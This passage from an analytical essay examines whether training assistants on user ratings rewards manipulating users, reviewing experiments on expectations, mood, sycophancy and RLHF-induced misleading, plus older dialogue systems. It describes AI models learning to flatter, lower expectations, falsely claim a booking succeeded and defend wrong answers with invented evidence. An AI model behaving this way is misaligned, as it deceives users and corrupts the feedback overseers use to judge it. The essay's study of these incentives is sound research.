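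A short conversation meets few of the conditions under which shaping the user increases reward. Users react differently to the same message, so its effect is unreliable. A good mood can wear off within minutes, although a false belief may well last until the user gives a rating. Five turns may also be too few for the gain from shaping the user to make up for the reward lost while doing it.

The mismatch is greatest when the user gives only one final rating. Dividing that rating by an ever larger number of steps gives an average that approaches zero, whether or not the assistant influences the user. The theorem's two averages are then equal, so its premise can't hold. The theorem fits better when the same person rates an assistant repeatedly for months and the changes in that person persist.

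The flattery example shows why this does little to protect short conversations. Flattery can increase the reward after only two turns, because the user's better mood has its full effect on the only score that counts.

### Is good help the easiest route to a good rating?

Being useful may usually be the easiest way for an assistant to get a good rating. If so, training on ratings should mostly produce useful assistants that have little reason to manipulate anyone.

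This is convincing for easy tasks. A traveller who asks when check-in opens may give full marks to one correct sentence, and flattery can't raise a score that is already at the maximum.

Shaping the user is less likely to raise ratings when people can see results before they rate. A user who runs a piece of code and watches it fail is unlikely to be satisfied by a confident explanation. Shaping is also less likely to work on informed users. Someone who knows that refunds take ten days won't believe a warning that they take three weeks. Williams and colleagues expect that in real conversations resembling therapy, many people would rate a difficult but useful truth above validation of behaviour they know to be harmful.

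However, an assistant can both help and influence the user. For example, it can solve the problem and then flatter her in a closing sentence. If that sentence doesn't lower the quality of the answer and her score isn't already at the maximum, it increases the reward for any positive $\lambda$. The reply is therefore a good reason to expect plenty of help, but a weaker one to expect help without influence.

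Flattery also sacrifices less help when the task is harder. In the two-turn example, it gives up 60% of the help that the first turn could have provided. If a harder problem halves the available help and flattery still gives up 60% of it, the threshold for $\lambda$ falls from 0.6 to 0.3. When no message can improve the outcome, the threshold is zero.

Williams and colleagues' booking environment is close to this extreme, because the booking tool always fails and telling the user about the hidden error tends to earn a poor rating. Their trained models used all three remaining ways to get a better rating: claiming success, discouraging the user from making the trip, and asking for more details as if they had never attempted the booking.

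Real booking tools usually work, and when a booking fails, an honest assistant can often suggest another hotel. But a high overall success rate offers little protection against lying, because an assistant that sees the error can help honestly when the tool works and lie only when it doesn't. Suppose 95% of bookings succeed, and users rate a successful booking 5, an admitted failure 2 and a false confirmation 5. Consistent honesty then averages 4.85 and selective lying averages 5. The averages differ by only 0.15, but lying raises the rating by three points in each conversation where the booking fails.

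## Do people's ratings move with mood, expectations and beliefs?

In the flattery example, the user's mood had a weight of $\lambda$ in her rating, and whether flattery was worthwhile depended on the size of $\lambda$. Experiments with real people give some idea of that size. The evidence that ratings move is strongest for expectations and weakest for mood, but most of the experiments changed something other than an early message in a conversation.

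Relief can raise a user's rating, but it may follow either good help or a worry that the assistant itself created. The cleanest experiments keep the help the same and change something else, so that better help can't explain a change in the rating.

### Expectations

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a trip by text chat with what they believed was an AI agent. One of five trained customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, using a fixed database of hotels and flights. Before the chat, participants either read no description of the bot or read that it was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The workers did not know which description each participant had seen. The analysis covered 140 people.

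| Average on a five-point scale | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the agent | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who expected less gave higher scores. The kinds of words used in the chats did not differ significantly between the groups, so the descriptions probably changed the scores without changing the service.

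The group that expected usability to be 0.69 points lower than the other group did before the chat rated it 0.44 points higher afterwards. If the description affected ratings only by changing expected usability, each point taken off that expectation added about $0.44/0.69 \approx 0.64$ points to the later rating. This estimate is rough because both gaps are uncertain and the word "toddler" suggests more than a lack of competence.

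The usability gap is about half a standard deviation, as large as the effect assumed earlier for the three-week warning, so training could easily detect it.

A smaller reduction in expectations may have little effect, however. In a second study, with about 20 people per description, willingness to keep using the agent averaged 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a young student, 3.45 as a recent graduate and 3.35 as a trained professional. Only the toddler description stood out. If users of chat assistants react the same way, a warning about a slightly longer wait may not help.

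Low expectations can also lower a rating. Khadpe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review and lower after reading a negative one. In their own study, people were more willing to cooperate with an agent described as warm (4.23 against 3.85). Psychologists call a shift towards the expectation **assimilation** and a shift away from it **contrast**. A developer might not know which effect an opening message will have, but training would reinforce whichever opening earned higher scores.

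In a third study, though, people who only read a description were much less willing to try an agent presented as less competent, scoring it 1.50 against 2.95. A company would care about losing those customers, but end-of-conversation ratings miss them because they never start a conversation.

An assistant can benefit from lower expectations without deceiving anyone. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email tool that highlighted meeting requests and handled only 10 of 20 emails correctly. In earlier tests, users had expected it to be about 75% accurate. Before using it, some participants saw a gauge showing its true accuracy of 50%, others saw examples of how it made decisions, and others got a slider controlling how readily it flagged a sentence.

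Among people who used a version that missed eight meeting requests, those who saw one of these preparations rated their satisfaction at 4.43 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.86 for those who saw none. Across the experiment, the prepared participants were no faster or more accurate at the task, so the preparation seems to have changed their opinion of the tool but not their performance.

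The evidence is weaker than in the travel experiment. The difference in satisfaction was only borderline significant, and preparing users had no benefit in another version of the tool, whose errors were mostly false alarms. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this version already met users' expectations, so there was little disappointment to prevent. That is plausible, but they found the benefit only after analysing the versions separately. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, but it also gave users a sense of control, which may please them whatever they expected.

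The two versions were equally accurate, but users judged the one with more false alarms to be right about 71% of the time and the one with more missed requests about 58% of the time. This is not necessarily a bias, because users can ignore a false alarm at a glance but have to find and schedule a missed request by hand. A gap between ratings and accuracy can therefore reflect a real difference in usefulness.

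### Mood

Mood could affect a rating because people judge how good something was partly by how they feel, and they can mistake a feeling that has another cause for a reaction to the thing itself. This account is known as **mood as information**. If it is right, the effect should shrink when people notice the other cause, so a user who recognises flattery might discount it.

Student evaluations of teaching provide the most direct test. Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee gave university students miniature chocolate bars on the day they evaluated their courses. According to The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments* (2007), the study took place in large lecture classes with one professor and two discussion sections taught by the same assistant, and the chocolate improved the evaluations. Youmans posed as a member of the student government and said the bars were left over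 from an earlier event, as The Sundial's *Many people love chocolate, but could it change your mind* reports. The students therefore had no reason to thank the teacher, which makes mood a more likely explanation than gratitude.

In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial on an emergency medicine course and found that chocolate cookies also raised ratings. Because the two experiments agree, it is somewhat less likely that the chocolate result was a fluke. But cookies served during a class may make it more enjoyable, so the higher ratings could partly be an accurate reflection of a more pleasant session.

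Both experiments support the argument only by analogy, because the students' better mood came from food and not from anything the teacher said. The evidence from chatbots is less favourable. Describing the travel agent as warm had no significant effect on its usability scores or on people's willingness to keep using it. The cheerful chatbots trained by Jaques and colleagues did not get better quality ratings either. Mood may affect ratings in general but too little to matter in a five-turn chat about a refund.

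### The order of good and bad moments

A rating of a whole conversation also depends on how the user combines its good and bad moments. According to the **peak-end rule**, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

Suppose a user would score the five turns of a steadily worsening conversation 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those of a steadily improving one 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both conversations average 3. If her overall rating weights that average and the last turn's score equally, she gives the worsening conversation a 2 and the improving one a 4. An assistant that has good news on the first turn would then get a higher rating by saving it for the last.

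In laboratory web searches, people's satisfaction with a whole session correlates most strongly with their satisfaction with the last query. This fits the idea that endings matter most. But people often stop searching once they find what they want, so the last query is often the one that succeeded, and that alone could explain part of the correlation.

Earlier items can also change the standard people apply to later ones. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, people judging whether documents were relevant to a search tended to label a document differently depending on the quality of the one they had just judged. A similar effect could raise a chatbot's score if a poor first offer made an ordinary second offer look good.

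Switching to third-party raters would not remove effects of order, because a stranger reads the messages in the same order as the user did.

### False beliefs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after the model trained on rewards designed to imitate human approval.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

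For the reading questions, one reward model imitated people's judgements on this kind of task, and the other learned general preferences from users who compared chatbots online. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how evaluators tended to check code.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | All verdicts wrong before training | All verdicts wrong after training |
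|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

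The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Some of their incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

A later re-analysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training set-up, including truncated inputs. A model that can't see the relevant part of a passage can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward mainly by being persuasive. The booking environment described earlier has the same weakness, because its booking tool always fails.

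Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the reading task with the general reward. A newer base model and minor fixes for realism made the misleading behaviour disappear, but the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the main bugs, training appeared to make the model much better at answering correctly. They did not re-run the programming task, in which about 35% of the prompts had also been cut short.

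The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The bugs they describe affected how the models were trained, but the evaluators judged the outputs in front of them, so their verdicts still show that some wrong answers win approval much more often than others, even from people paid to catch mistakes.

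A user rating her own conversation isn't paid to check the answer, but she may know her own case well and has more to lose than a paid rater if the answer is wrong. The experiment used single answers and raters who had not talked to the model, so it can't show how false beliefs build up over several turns.

### Agreement and flattery

Researchers use the word **sycophancy** for a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them. A 2023 paper by Sharma and others found that human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when those responses are no more truthful. Its human experiments were less natural than the rest of the paper because they used a model explicitly instructed to deceive people, as Wen and colleagues point out.

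More recent studies let people talk to sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants placed more trust in a sycophantic model's abilities and moral integrity. Trust isn't the same as a satisfaction score, but people who trust an assistant more are probably less likely to check what it tells them.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides the most detailed ratings. Naveed and Fain assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions of the same model and asked them to discuss three contested policies, such as a four-day working week, for up to seven turns each. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

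On a five-point scale, the version that put accuracy first scored lower than the ordinary model by 0.64 points for satisfaction, 0.78 for respect and 0.52 for trust. In separate tests, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

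The most accurate version got the worst ratings, but this doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred false answers. The accuracy tests used different questions from the policy discussions, which often had no correct answer. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree. People may have disliked how it disagreed, in which case a more tactful version could have been just as accurate and more popular.

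Users rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model. This is evidence against a simple reading of the flattery example, in which each extra unit of good mood adds the same amount to the score. However, the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time in standard tests, and its average satisfaction score was 4.41 out of 5. That left little room for ratings to rise, so the result can't show whether more flattery would raise them for an assistant that starts out blunt or gets lower scores.

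The ratings may also have missed a benefit of disagreement. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary model. If they had been overconfident, some may have got more from a conversation they enjoyed less. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it had no independent measure of how confident they should have been.

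In another experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and an automated grader scored the drafts. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. People can therefore like an assistant less without getting worse results from it, at least on a fairly easy task.

Agreeing with people doesn't always increase their trust in an assistant. In several studies cited by Naveed and Fain, the effect depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed its agreement. They also cite an experiment by Bo and others in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

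### How close do these experiments come to a rated conversation?

An ideal test would change one early message in a real conversation, keep the help the same and compare the ratings at the end. None of these experiments does exactly that.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Did people hold a conversation with several turns? | Was the help the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | A description shown before the chat | Yes | Very nearly |
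| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | The assistant's behaviour in every turn | Yes | No |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Information or controls offered before use | No | Nearly, though the slider gave users some control |
| Chocolate and cookies | Food | No | Roughly, though cookies may improve a class |
| Wen and colleagues | Whether the model had been trained | No | No, but they measured correctness separately |

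Naveed and Fain's participants had real conversations, but the assistant behaved the same way throughout each one. Participants may have given the version that put accuracy first low scores entirely because of its final messages. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agreeing with a user on the first turn makes her rate the assistant more generously on the seventh.

The travel experiment comes closest, because an assistant could easily send the description as its opening message. Khadpe and colleagues suggest something similar for products that have been advertised as highly competent: once the conversation starts, the agent could lower expectations by saying that "I'm still learning how to best respond to questions like yours". They didn't test this line, but if it works as well as the descriptions did, training a policy on final ratings would reward using it. The line would be honest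 for an assistant that often makes mistakes, but one that rarely makes them would get the same higher rating for understating its ability.

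## What happened when dialogue systems were trained on user satisfaction?

Researchers began training dialogue systems on measures of user satisfaction in the late 1990s. A typical system answered telephone calls, made frequent errors in recognizing speech, and chose each message from a short list written by its designers. Over the next two decades, researchers based the reward on task completion, a formula fitted to surveys, callers' own judgments, experts' ratings, and scores from people who only wanted to chat. None of the studies appears to report a system that learned to change its users to get a better score, but most of these systems had little opportunity to do so, and most of the studies would not have detected it.

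### A formula fitted to a survey

A telephone system for train times can confirm every detail, which is slow but reliable, or it can carry on and let callers correct it. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, developed a method for working out how much each of these qualities matters to users:

1. Users carry out set tasks, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and then fill in a satisfaction survey.
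2. Researchers measure how many of the required details the system and the user got right.
3. They count the costs of the conversation, such as its length and the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings.
4. A linear regression finds the weights on success and costs that best predict the survey scores.
5. The fitted formula then predicts satisfaction in new conversations, so researchers no longer need the survey.

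The measure of success is the kappa statistic,

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of details that match the answer key for the task and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance. In the paper's invented data, one system gets 79.5% of details right when chance alone would give 7.9%, so its $\kappa$ is 0.777.

The formula for predicted satisfaction is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i),$$

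where each $c_i$ is a cost and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are the weights from the regression. $N$ converts each measure into the number of standard deviations above its average, which puts them all on the same scale.

For sixteen invented users, the regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repairs. Two of these users got every detail right, which puts them 0.73 standard deviations above average for success. One conversation needed few repairs (0.69 standard deviations below average) and the other hardly any (1.47 below). Their predicted scores are therefore

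$$0.40 \times 0.73 + 0.78 \times 0.69 \approx 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.40 \times 0.73 + 0.78 \times 1.47 \approx 1.4.$$

The second user was indeed more satisfied, with a survey score of 6 against 4.

A formula like this weakens the incentive to flatter. If flattery raises a user's survey score but changes neither success nor repairs, it earns no extra reward. Mood can still affect the result through the things the formula counts. For example, if cheerful callers interrupt less and the formula penalises interruptions, training slightly rewards cheering callers up.

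### ELVIS and the final state of a conversation

Walker and colleagues proposed the formula as a way to evaluate systems. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, then used one as a reward. Her system, ELVIS, let people hear their email over the telephone. She collected 219 training conversations from 73 users, with ELVIS choosing at random between:

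- leading the conversation with specific questions, or letting the user say what she wanted;
- three ways of summarising a folder of messages;
- three ways of responding when several messages matched a request, such as reading out the first one or asking the user to choose.

After each conversation, the user filled in a survey, and a regression on these surveys produced the formula

$$0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}.$$

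Comp records whether the user thought she had completed the task. MRS measures how well the speech recogniser understood her. The last two terms are how often she interrupted and how often ELVIS told her it had not understood.

Walker made the formula's value for each conversation the utility of its final state and gave every earlier step a reward of zero. The value of choosing strategy $a$ in state $S_i$ is then

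$$U(a,S_i)=\sum_j M^a_{ij}\,\max_{a'}U(a',S_j),$$

where $M^a_{ij}$ is the probability that the strategy leads to state $S_j$. Early choices therefore get credit for what tends to follow them, as they do with an end-of-conversation rating.

ELVIS learned to lead the conversation, to read the first matching message immediately, and usually to summarise messages by sender or subject, whichever was more informative. Six new users then held 18 conversations with the trained version. Their average satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in training. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047).

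The test was small, with only six people, and it compared the trained version with randomly chosen strategies. Training conversations in which ELVIS happened to lead averaged 28.9 for user satisfaction, so about a third of the improvement could have come from having ELVIS lead. Conversations with the trained version also took longer, averaging 369 seconds, up from 312.

Walker did not use a simpler reward based only on user satisfaction because it would ignore whether the system helped with the task. A reward based only on task completion would not have distinguished between the strategies, since users could complete the tasks with any of them.

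The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction. The other 61% presumably included much of the effect of mood, expectations and personal taste, and that part did not affect the reward. The survey was more exposed to these influences, because one question asked whether ELVIS had worked the way the user expected. A system trained directly on the survey could have earned more reward by lowering the user's expectations.

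In the formula, Comp records whether the user thought she had succeeded, so a system that wrongly convinced her it had found the right message would get the same credit as one that had found it. Walker chose this measure because it had predicted satisfaction better than an objective check of success.

The positive weight on rejections is odd because a system could raise its predicted score by claiming not to understand. The weight may be a side effect of the regression, since rejections also enter the recognition score. A program free to write its own messages could exploit it without changing the user, which would be feedback gaming. ELVIS couldn't choose to do this because its designers had fixed when it rejected an utterance.

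### Task completion as the reward

NJFun was a dialogue system that gave callers information about things to do in New Jersey. At the end of each call, it asked for a rating of "good", "so-so" or "bad". In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) trained it to maximise task completion rather than these ratings, and report that training measurably improved the completion rate.

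NJFun learned when to ask open questions and when to confirm what it had heard. Singh and colleagues point out that some users like frequent confirmation even when it is unnecessary, because it gives them confidence that the system understands them. Unnecessary confirmations are a mild example of messages that improve a caller's impression without improving the result. Because NJFun was rewarded for task completion, a confirmation was worthwhile only if it helped the caller find what she wanted. If the reward had come from callers' judgments instead, NJFun might have learned to reassure people with needless questions.

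Task completion is hard to use as a reward with ordinary callers because researchers usually don't know what those callers want. They can check completion when they have assigned the task.

### Learning from callers' verdicts

*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes a Cambridge system that helped people find pubs and restaurants and was trained directly on callers' verdicts. Paid crowdworkers phoned the system with assigned tasks, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, then pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system earned 20 points for a reported success and lost one point for each turn.

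The system started with random behaviour and updated its policy after every call. Within 680 calls, it performed about as well as a policy trained on a user simulator. The researchers continued the experiment for 24 days, collecting 2,960 calls from 252 people.

At first, callers' verdicts rose and fell with an objective measure of whether the system had provided everything the task required. At around the 1,500th call, the two diverged. The researchers compared verdicts with completion under three policies:

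| Policy | Calls rated successful | Tasks fully completed | Completed tasks rated successful | Incomplete tasks rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on a simulator | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

Among the calls used for learning, the task was incomplete in about a third of those that callers rated successful. Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers can easily recognise failure when a system behaves erratically, but judge less accurately and are more inclined to report success once it behaves sensibly.

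This reduces the difference in reward between success and failure. Under the random policy, completing the task was associated with $20 \times (0.80-0.26) = 10.8$ more points from the verdict. Under the simulator-trained policy, which sounded better, the difference was only 5.2 points.

This result is good evidence that callers' verdicts can be systematically wrong. The policy with the highest rate of mistaken approval had learned from a simulator, not from callers, so the result is not evidence that training on callers' verdicts taught the system to mislead anyone. The mistaken approvals may also have been simple oversights. With a good policy, an incomplete call may lack only a postcode, and the caller may have forgotten that she was supposed to ask for one.

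Callers' standards may also have changed, since each person made about twelve calls on average, which is enough to learn what to expect from the system. These figures can't separate that effect from the others.

### Filtering the verdicts

In simulation, the Cambridge system performed fairly well when it misunderstood up to half of what users told it, but much less well when 30% of its rewards were wrong. The researchers therefore looked for ways to remove mistaken verdicts. They retrained a policy on the 1,362 calls in which the verdict matched whether the task had been fully completed. This policy did better in simulation than one trained on all 1,952 calls.

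The follow-up, *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013), also used only calls in which the two measures agreed, according to *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016). When Su and colleagues tried this filter, they needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

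The filter still leaves an incentive to please callers without helping them. It stops an unsuccessful call from counting as a success, but it discards calls in which the caller mistook a failure for a success instead of penalising them. In an invented example, callers recognise every completed task. One opening completes 60 tasks out of 100, and callers notice all 40 failures. Another completes only 50, but callers mistake half of the 50 failures for successes. The filter discards those 25 calls, so the second opening has 50 successes in 75 calls, or 67%, and appears better than the first, which has 60%.

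### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Su and colleagues used a different method that didn't require knowing the caller's task. They trained a reward model alongside the policy to estimate the probability that a call had succeeded. After an initial period, the system asked the caller for a verdict only if this probability was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise, it used the model's estimate as the reward. The model also allowed for some random error in callers' verdicts.

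Each policy needed only about 150 verdicts over 850 calls. Between calls 500 and 850, users rated 90.9% of these policies' calls successful, compared with 87.1% for a policy that learned from every verdict as given. This difference was statistically significant, although there had been no significant difference between calls 400 and 500. Both figures are users' judgements, so they don't show which policy completed more tasks.

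Allowing for noise helps with callers who press the wrong button at random, but it doesn't correct for bias, so the influence incentive remains. If one opening made callers in general rate more generously, this model, like any reward model fitted to users' ratings, would learn to reward that opening.

The model's input limited what it could learn about mood. It received 74 numbers for each turn, including the caller's likely intention, the system's action and the turn number, but nothing about tone of voice. Across three training runs, the system relied on the model's estimate in 2,096 calls. Callers considered 204 of those calls to be failures, and the model identified only about half of them.

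### Experts in place of users

Other researchers used *Interaction Quality*, a score that experts, rather than users, give to the exchanges in a recorded conversation. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a "less subjective variant of user satisfaction" and credits Ultes and colleagues with a 2017 model that used it to estimate satisfaction during a conversation. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) cites one earlier study in which users rated each turn and another in which expert annotators did.

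*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) used estimated Interaction Quality as a reward for training dialogue policies. The estimator, a neural network, learned from experts' ratings of conversations with a bus information service. It used only general features of the interaction, without information about the task. The paper reports good results for both task success and user satisfaction when policies were trained with this reward in five other domains.

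Ratings from experts, or any other third party, keep the user's mood out of the training labels. But an estimator that has no information about the task can't distinguish a correct bus time from a wrong one given in a smooth conversation. The policies' success rates suggest that smooth conversations and correct answers usually went together in these systems. That might not hold for a policy that could produce fluent false answers.

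Some researchers instead based rewards on users' feelings. Fellows and colleagues list a 2019 chatbot that learned from an estimate of user sentiment, and a 2020 system with immediate rewards based on sentiment. They also give the main argument for looking beyond task completion, which is that a system can finish the task and still leave the user frustrated. This is a weakness of rewards like NJFun's, but a reward based on sentiment again lets the system earn reward by directly changing the user's mood, which those rewards had prevented.

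### Chatbots with no task

Conversations in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams, had no task whose completion could be checked. Alexa users who asked to chat got one of the competing chatbots at random. After the conversation, Amazon asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interested they were in talking to that chatbot again. The teams aimed for twenty-minute conversations with an average rating of 4.

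*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, an entry in the Amazon Alexa Prize competition. Several programs proposed replies, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on crowdsourced data and conversations with real users chose between them. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018), users gave the best version an average rating of 3.15 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for all the teams in the semi-finals, and its conversations averaged 14.5 to 16 turns. The teams' systems differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much reinforcement learning contributed.

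A system can influence a rating like this more easily than any of the earlier rewards. The rating measures whether the user wants to come back, so the system meets its goal by making her want to, whatever means it uses. A telephone system still had to find the restaurant, even if it made its callers cheerful.

*Athena 2.0* (2021), from another team, scored each conversation topic by multiplying the number of utterances on it by the rating of the whole conversation, then adding up the results across conversations. Ten utterances about films in a conversation rated 4 add 40 points, as do forty utterances in a conversation rated 1. Since ratings start at 1, not 0, keeping a bored user talking about a topic always adds to its score.

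In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) tried to fit a PARADISE formula to 32,235 of Athena's rated conversations. Their best model explained only about 13.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 39% for ELVIS. They suggest that ratings are subjective, and cite an earlier experiment in which students' personalities and expectations affected how they rated a chatbot.

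A low figure like this doesn't mean that a chatbot can easily influence its ratings. If users arrive with moods and expectations that the conversation doesn't change, these differences only add noise to the ratings. The model may also have lacked important information, such as how often the speech recogniser failed.

Conversation length was much easier to predict. A model using features that any chatbot could record explained 86% of its variation. The researchers conclude that length may be a more reliable measure for training, since volunteers talk at length only if they are engaged. They also cite work by Shalyminov and colleagues in which length worked as well as ratings when used as the reward for reinforcement learning.

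The prediction result is a weak argument for using length as a reward, because a measure that is easy to predict can still be the wrong one. Length and rating had a correlation of only 0.13. Two sample conversations ran to 41 exchanges, but one user rated theirs 5 and the other 1. The user who gave the 1 replied "I don't care" to two messages in a row about films. A reward for length would score both conversations equally, and would favour anything that discouraged people from leaving.

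### How much could these systems do to a user?

The early systems differed from today's language models in what they could send:

| System | What training could choose |
|---|---|
| ELVIS | Who leads, how to summarise messages, how to read them |
| NJFun | Who leads, whether to confirm |
| Gašić and colleagues (2011) | Eleven basic actions |
| Su and colleagues | Twenty actions, worded by templates |
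| MILABOT | Replies proposed by an ensemble of programs |

A short menu can still produce a huge number of policies. ELVIS had about a million, and NJFun had $2^{42}$, or more than four trillion. But none of them included a false warning about delays, because no message on the menu contained one. The designers had decided in advance what the system could send, which protected callers. NJFun tried its options at random on real people, so Singh and colleagues had to take particular care that every option made sense to the caller.

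MILABOT had less of this protection because some of its programs generated new text. A language model that writes every message itself has none unless developers add other limits. The good record of the telephone systems is therefore weak evidence of what the same rewards would produce today.

### What the researchers noticed

Several of these researchers noticed that users' judgments could change with their experience of a system, but they treated the change as a fact about users or an error in the reward, not as something a policy might learn to bring about. Walker warned that users' preferences might change as they gained experience with ELVIS, so the performance formula might have to change too. Singh and colleagues saw that needless confirmations could make people feel understood. Gašić and colleagues found that more sensible behaviour made callers more generous.

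The standards for evaluation didn't address the problem either. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) lists five requirements for a good evaluation method. The method should be automatic and repeatable, agree with human judgements, distinguish between systems, and explain which features matter. None of these requires that the system be unable to influence the person judging it.

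Many of the studies evaluated the trained system with the same kind of measure that had supplied its reward. Walker reported higher satisfaction, Su and colleagues reported more calls that users considered successful, and MILABOT's developers reported higher user scores. If one of these systems had learned to lower its users' expectations, its higher ratings would have looked like an improvement.

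## What if most users never rate?

Most people who use a chatbot never rate it. A developer who trains on ratings must decide how to treat conversations without one, and the system can earn more reward by changing which users rate it as well as what they think of it. The Cambridge telephone system largely avoided this problem because its callers were crowdworkers paid to use the system, and they rated each call afterward.

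### Why a rating might be missing

Let $O=1$ if the user rates a conversation and $O=0$ if she doesn't. Let $X$ be everything the developer has recorded about the conversation, and let $r$ be the rating she would give if she gave one. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Ratings are **missing completely at random** if $P(O=1\mid X,r)=P(O=1)$. For example, a server fault deletes one rating in ten, whatever the conversation was about.
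- They are **missing at random** if $P(O=1\mid X,r)=P(O=1\mid X)$. For example, programmers rate a chatbot more often than people who want recipes, but within each group satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.
- They are **missing not at random** if the chance of a rating still depends on $r$ when $X$ is known. For example, a user clicks thumbs-down because the answer annoyed her, and would have clicked nothing if it had been adequate.

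A server fault only reduces the amount of data the developer has. Programmers who rate more often than other users bias the results, but the developer can correct for this. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations about programming, where 50% of users are satisfied and 5% rate, and 1,000 about recipes, where 90% are satisfied and 1% rate. The developer receives 60 ratings, of which 34 (57%) are positive, although 70% of users are satisfied. If she averages the positive shares for the two topics, she gets the correct 70%.

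*Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft Copilot, raises the concern that thumbs ratings may not be comparable across tasks, because some types of users give feedback more often. The researchers therefore also asked a language model whether the assistant had completed each user's task.

No such averaging works for ratings that are missing not at random, because the record doesn't contain the thing that determines who rates.

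### Who rates?

Some of the best evidence comes from eBay. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. The researchers estimated how buyers really felt:

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of leaving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
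| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

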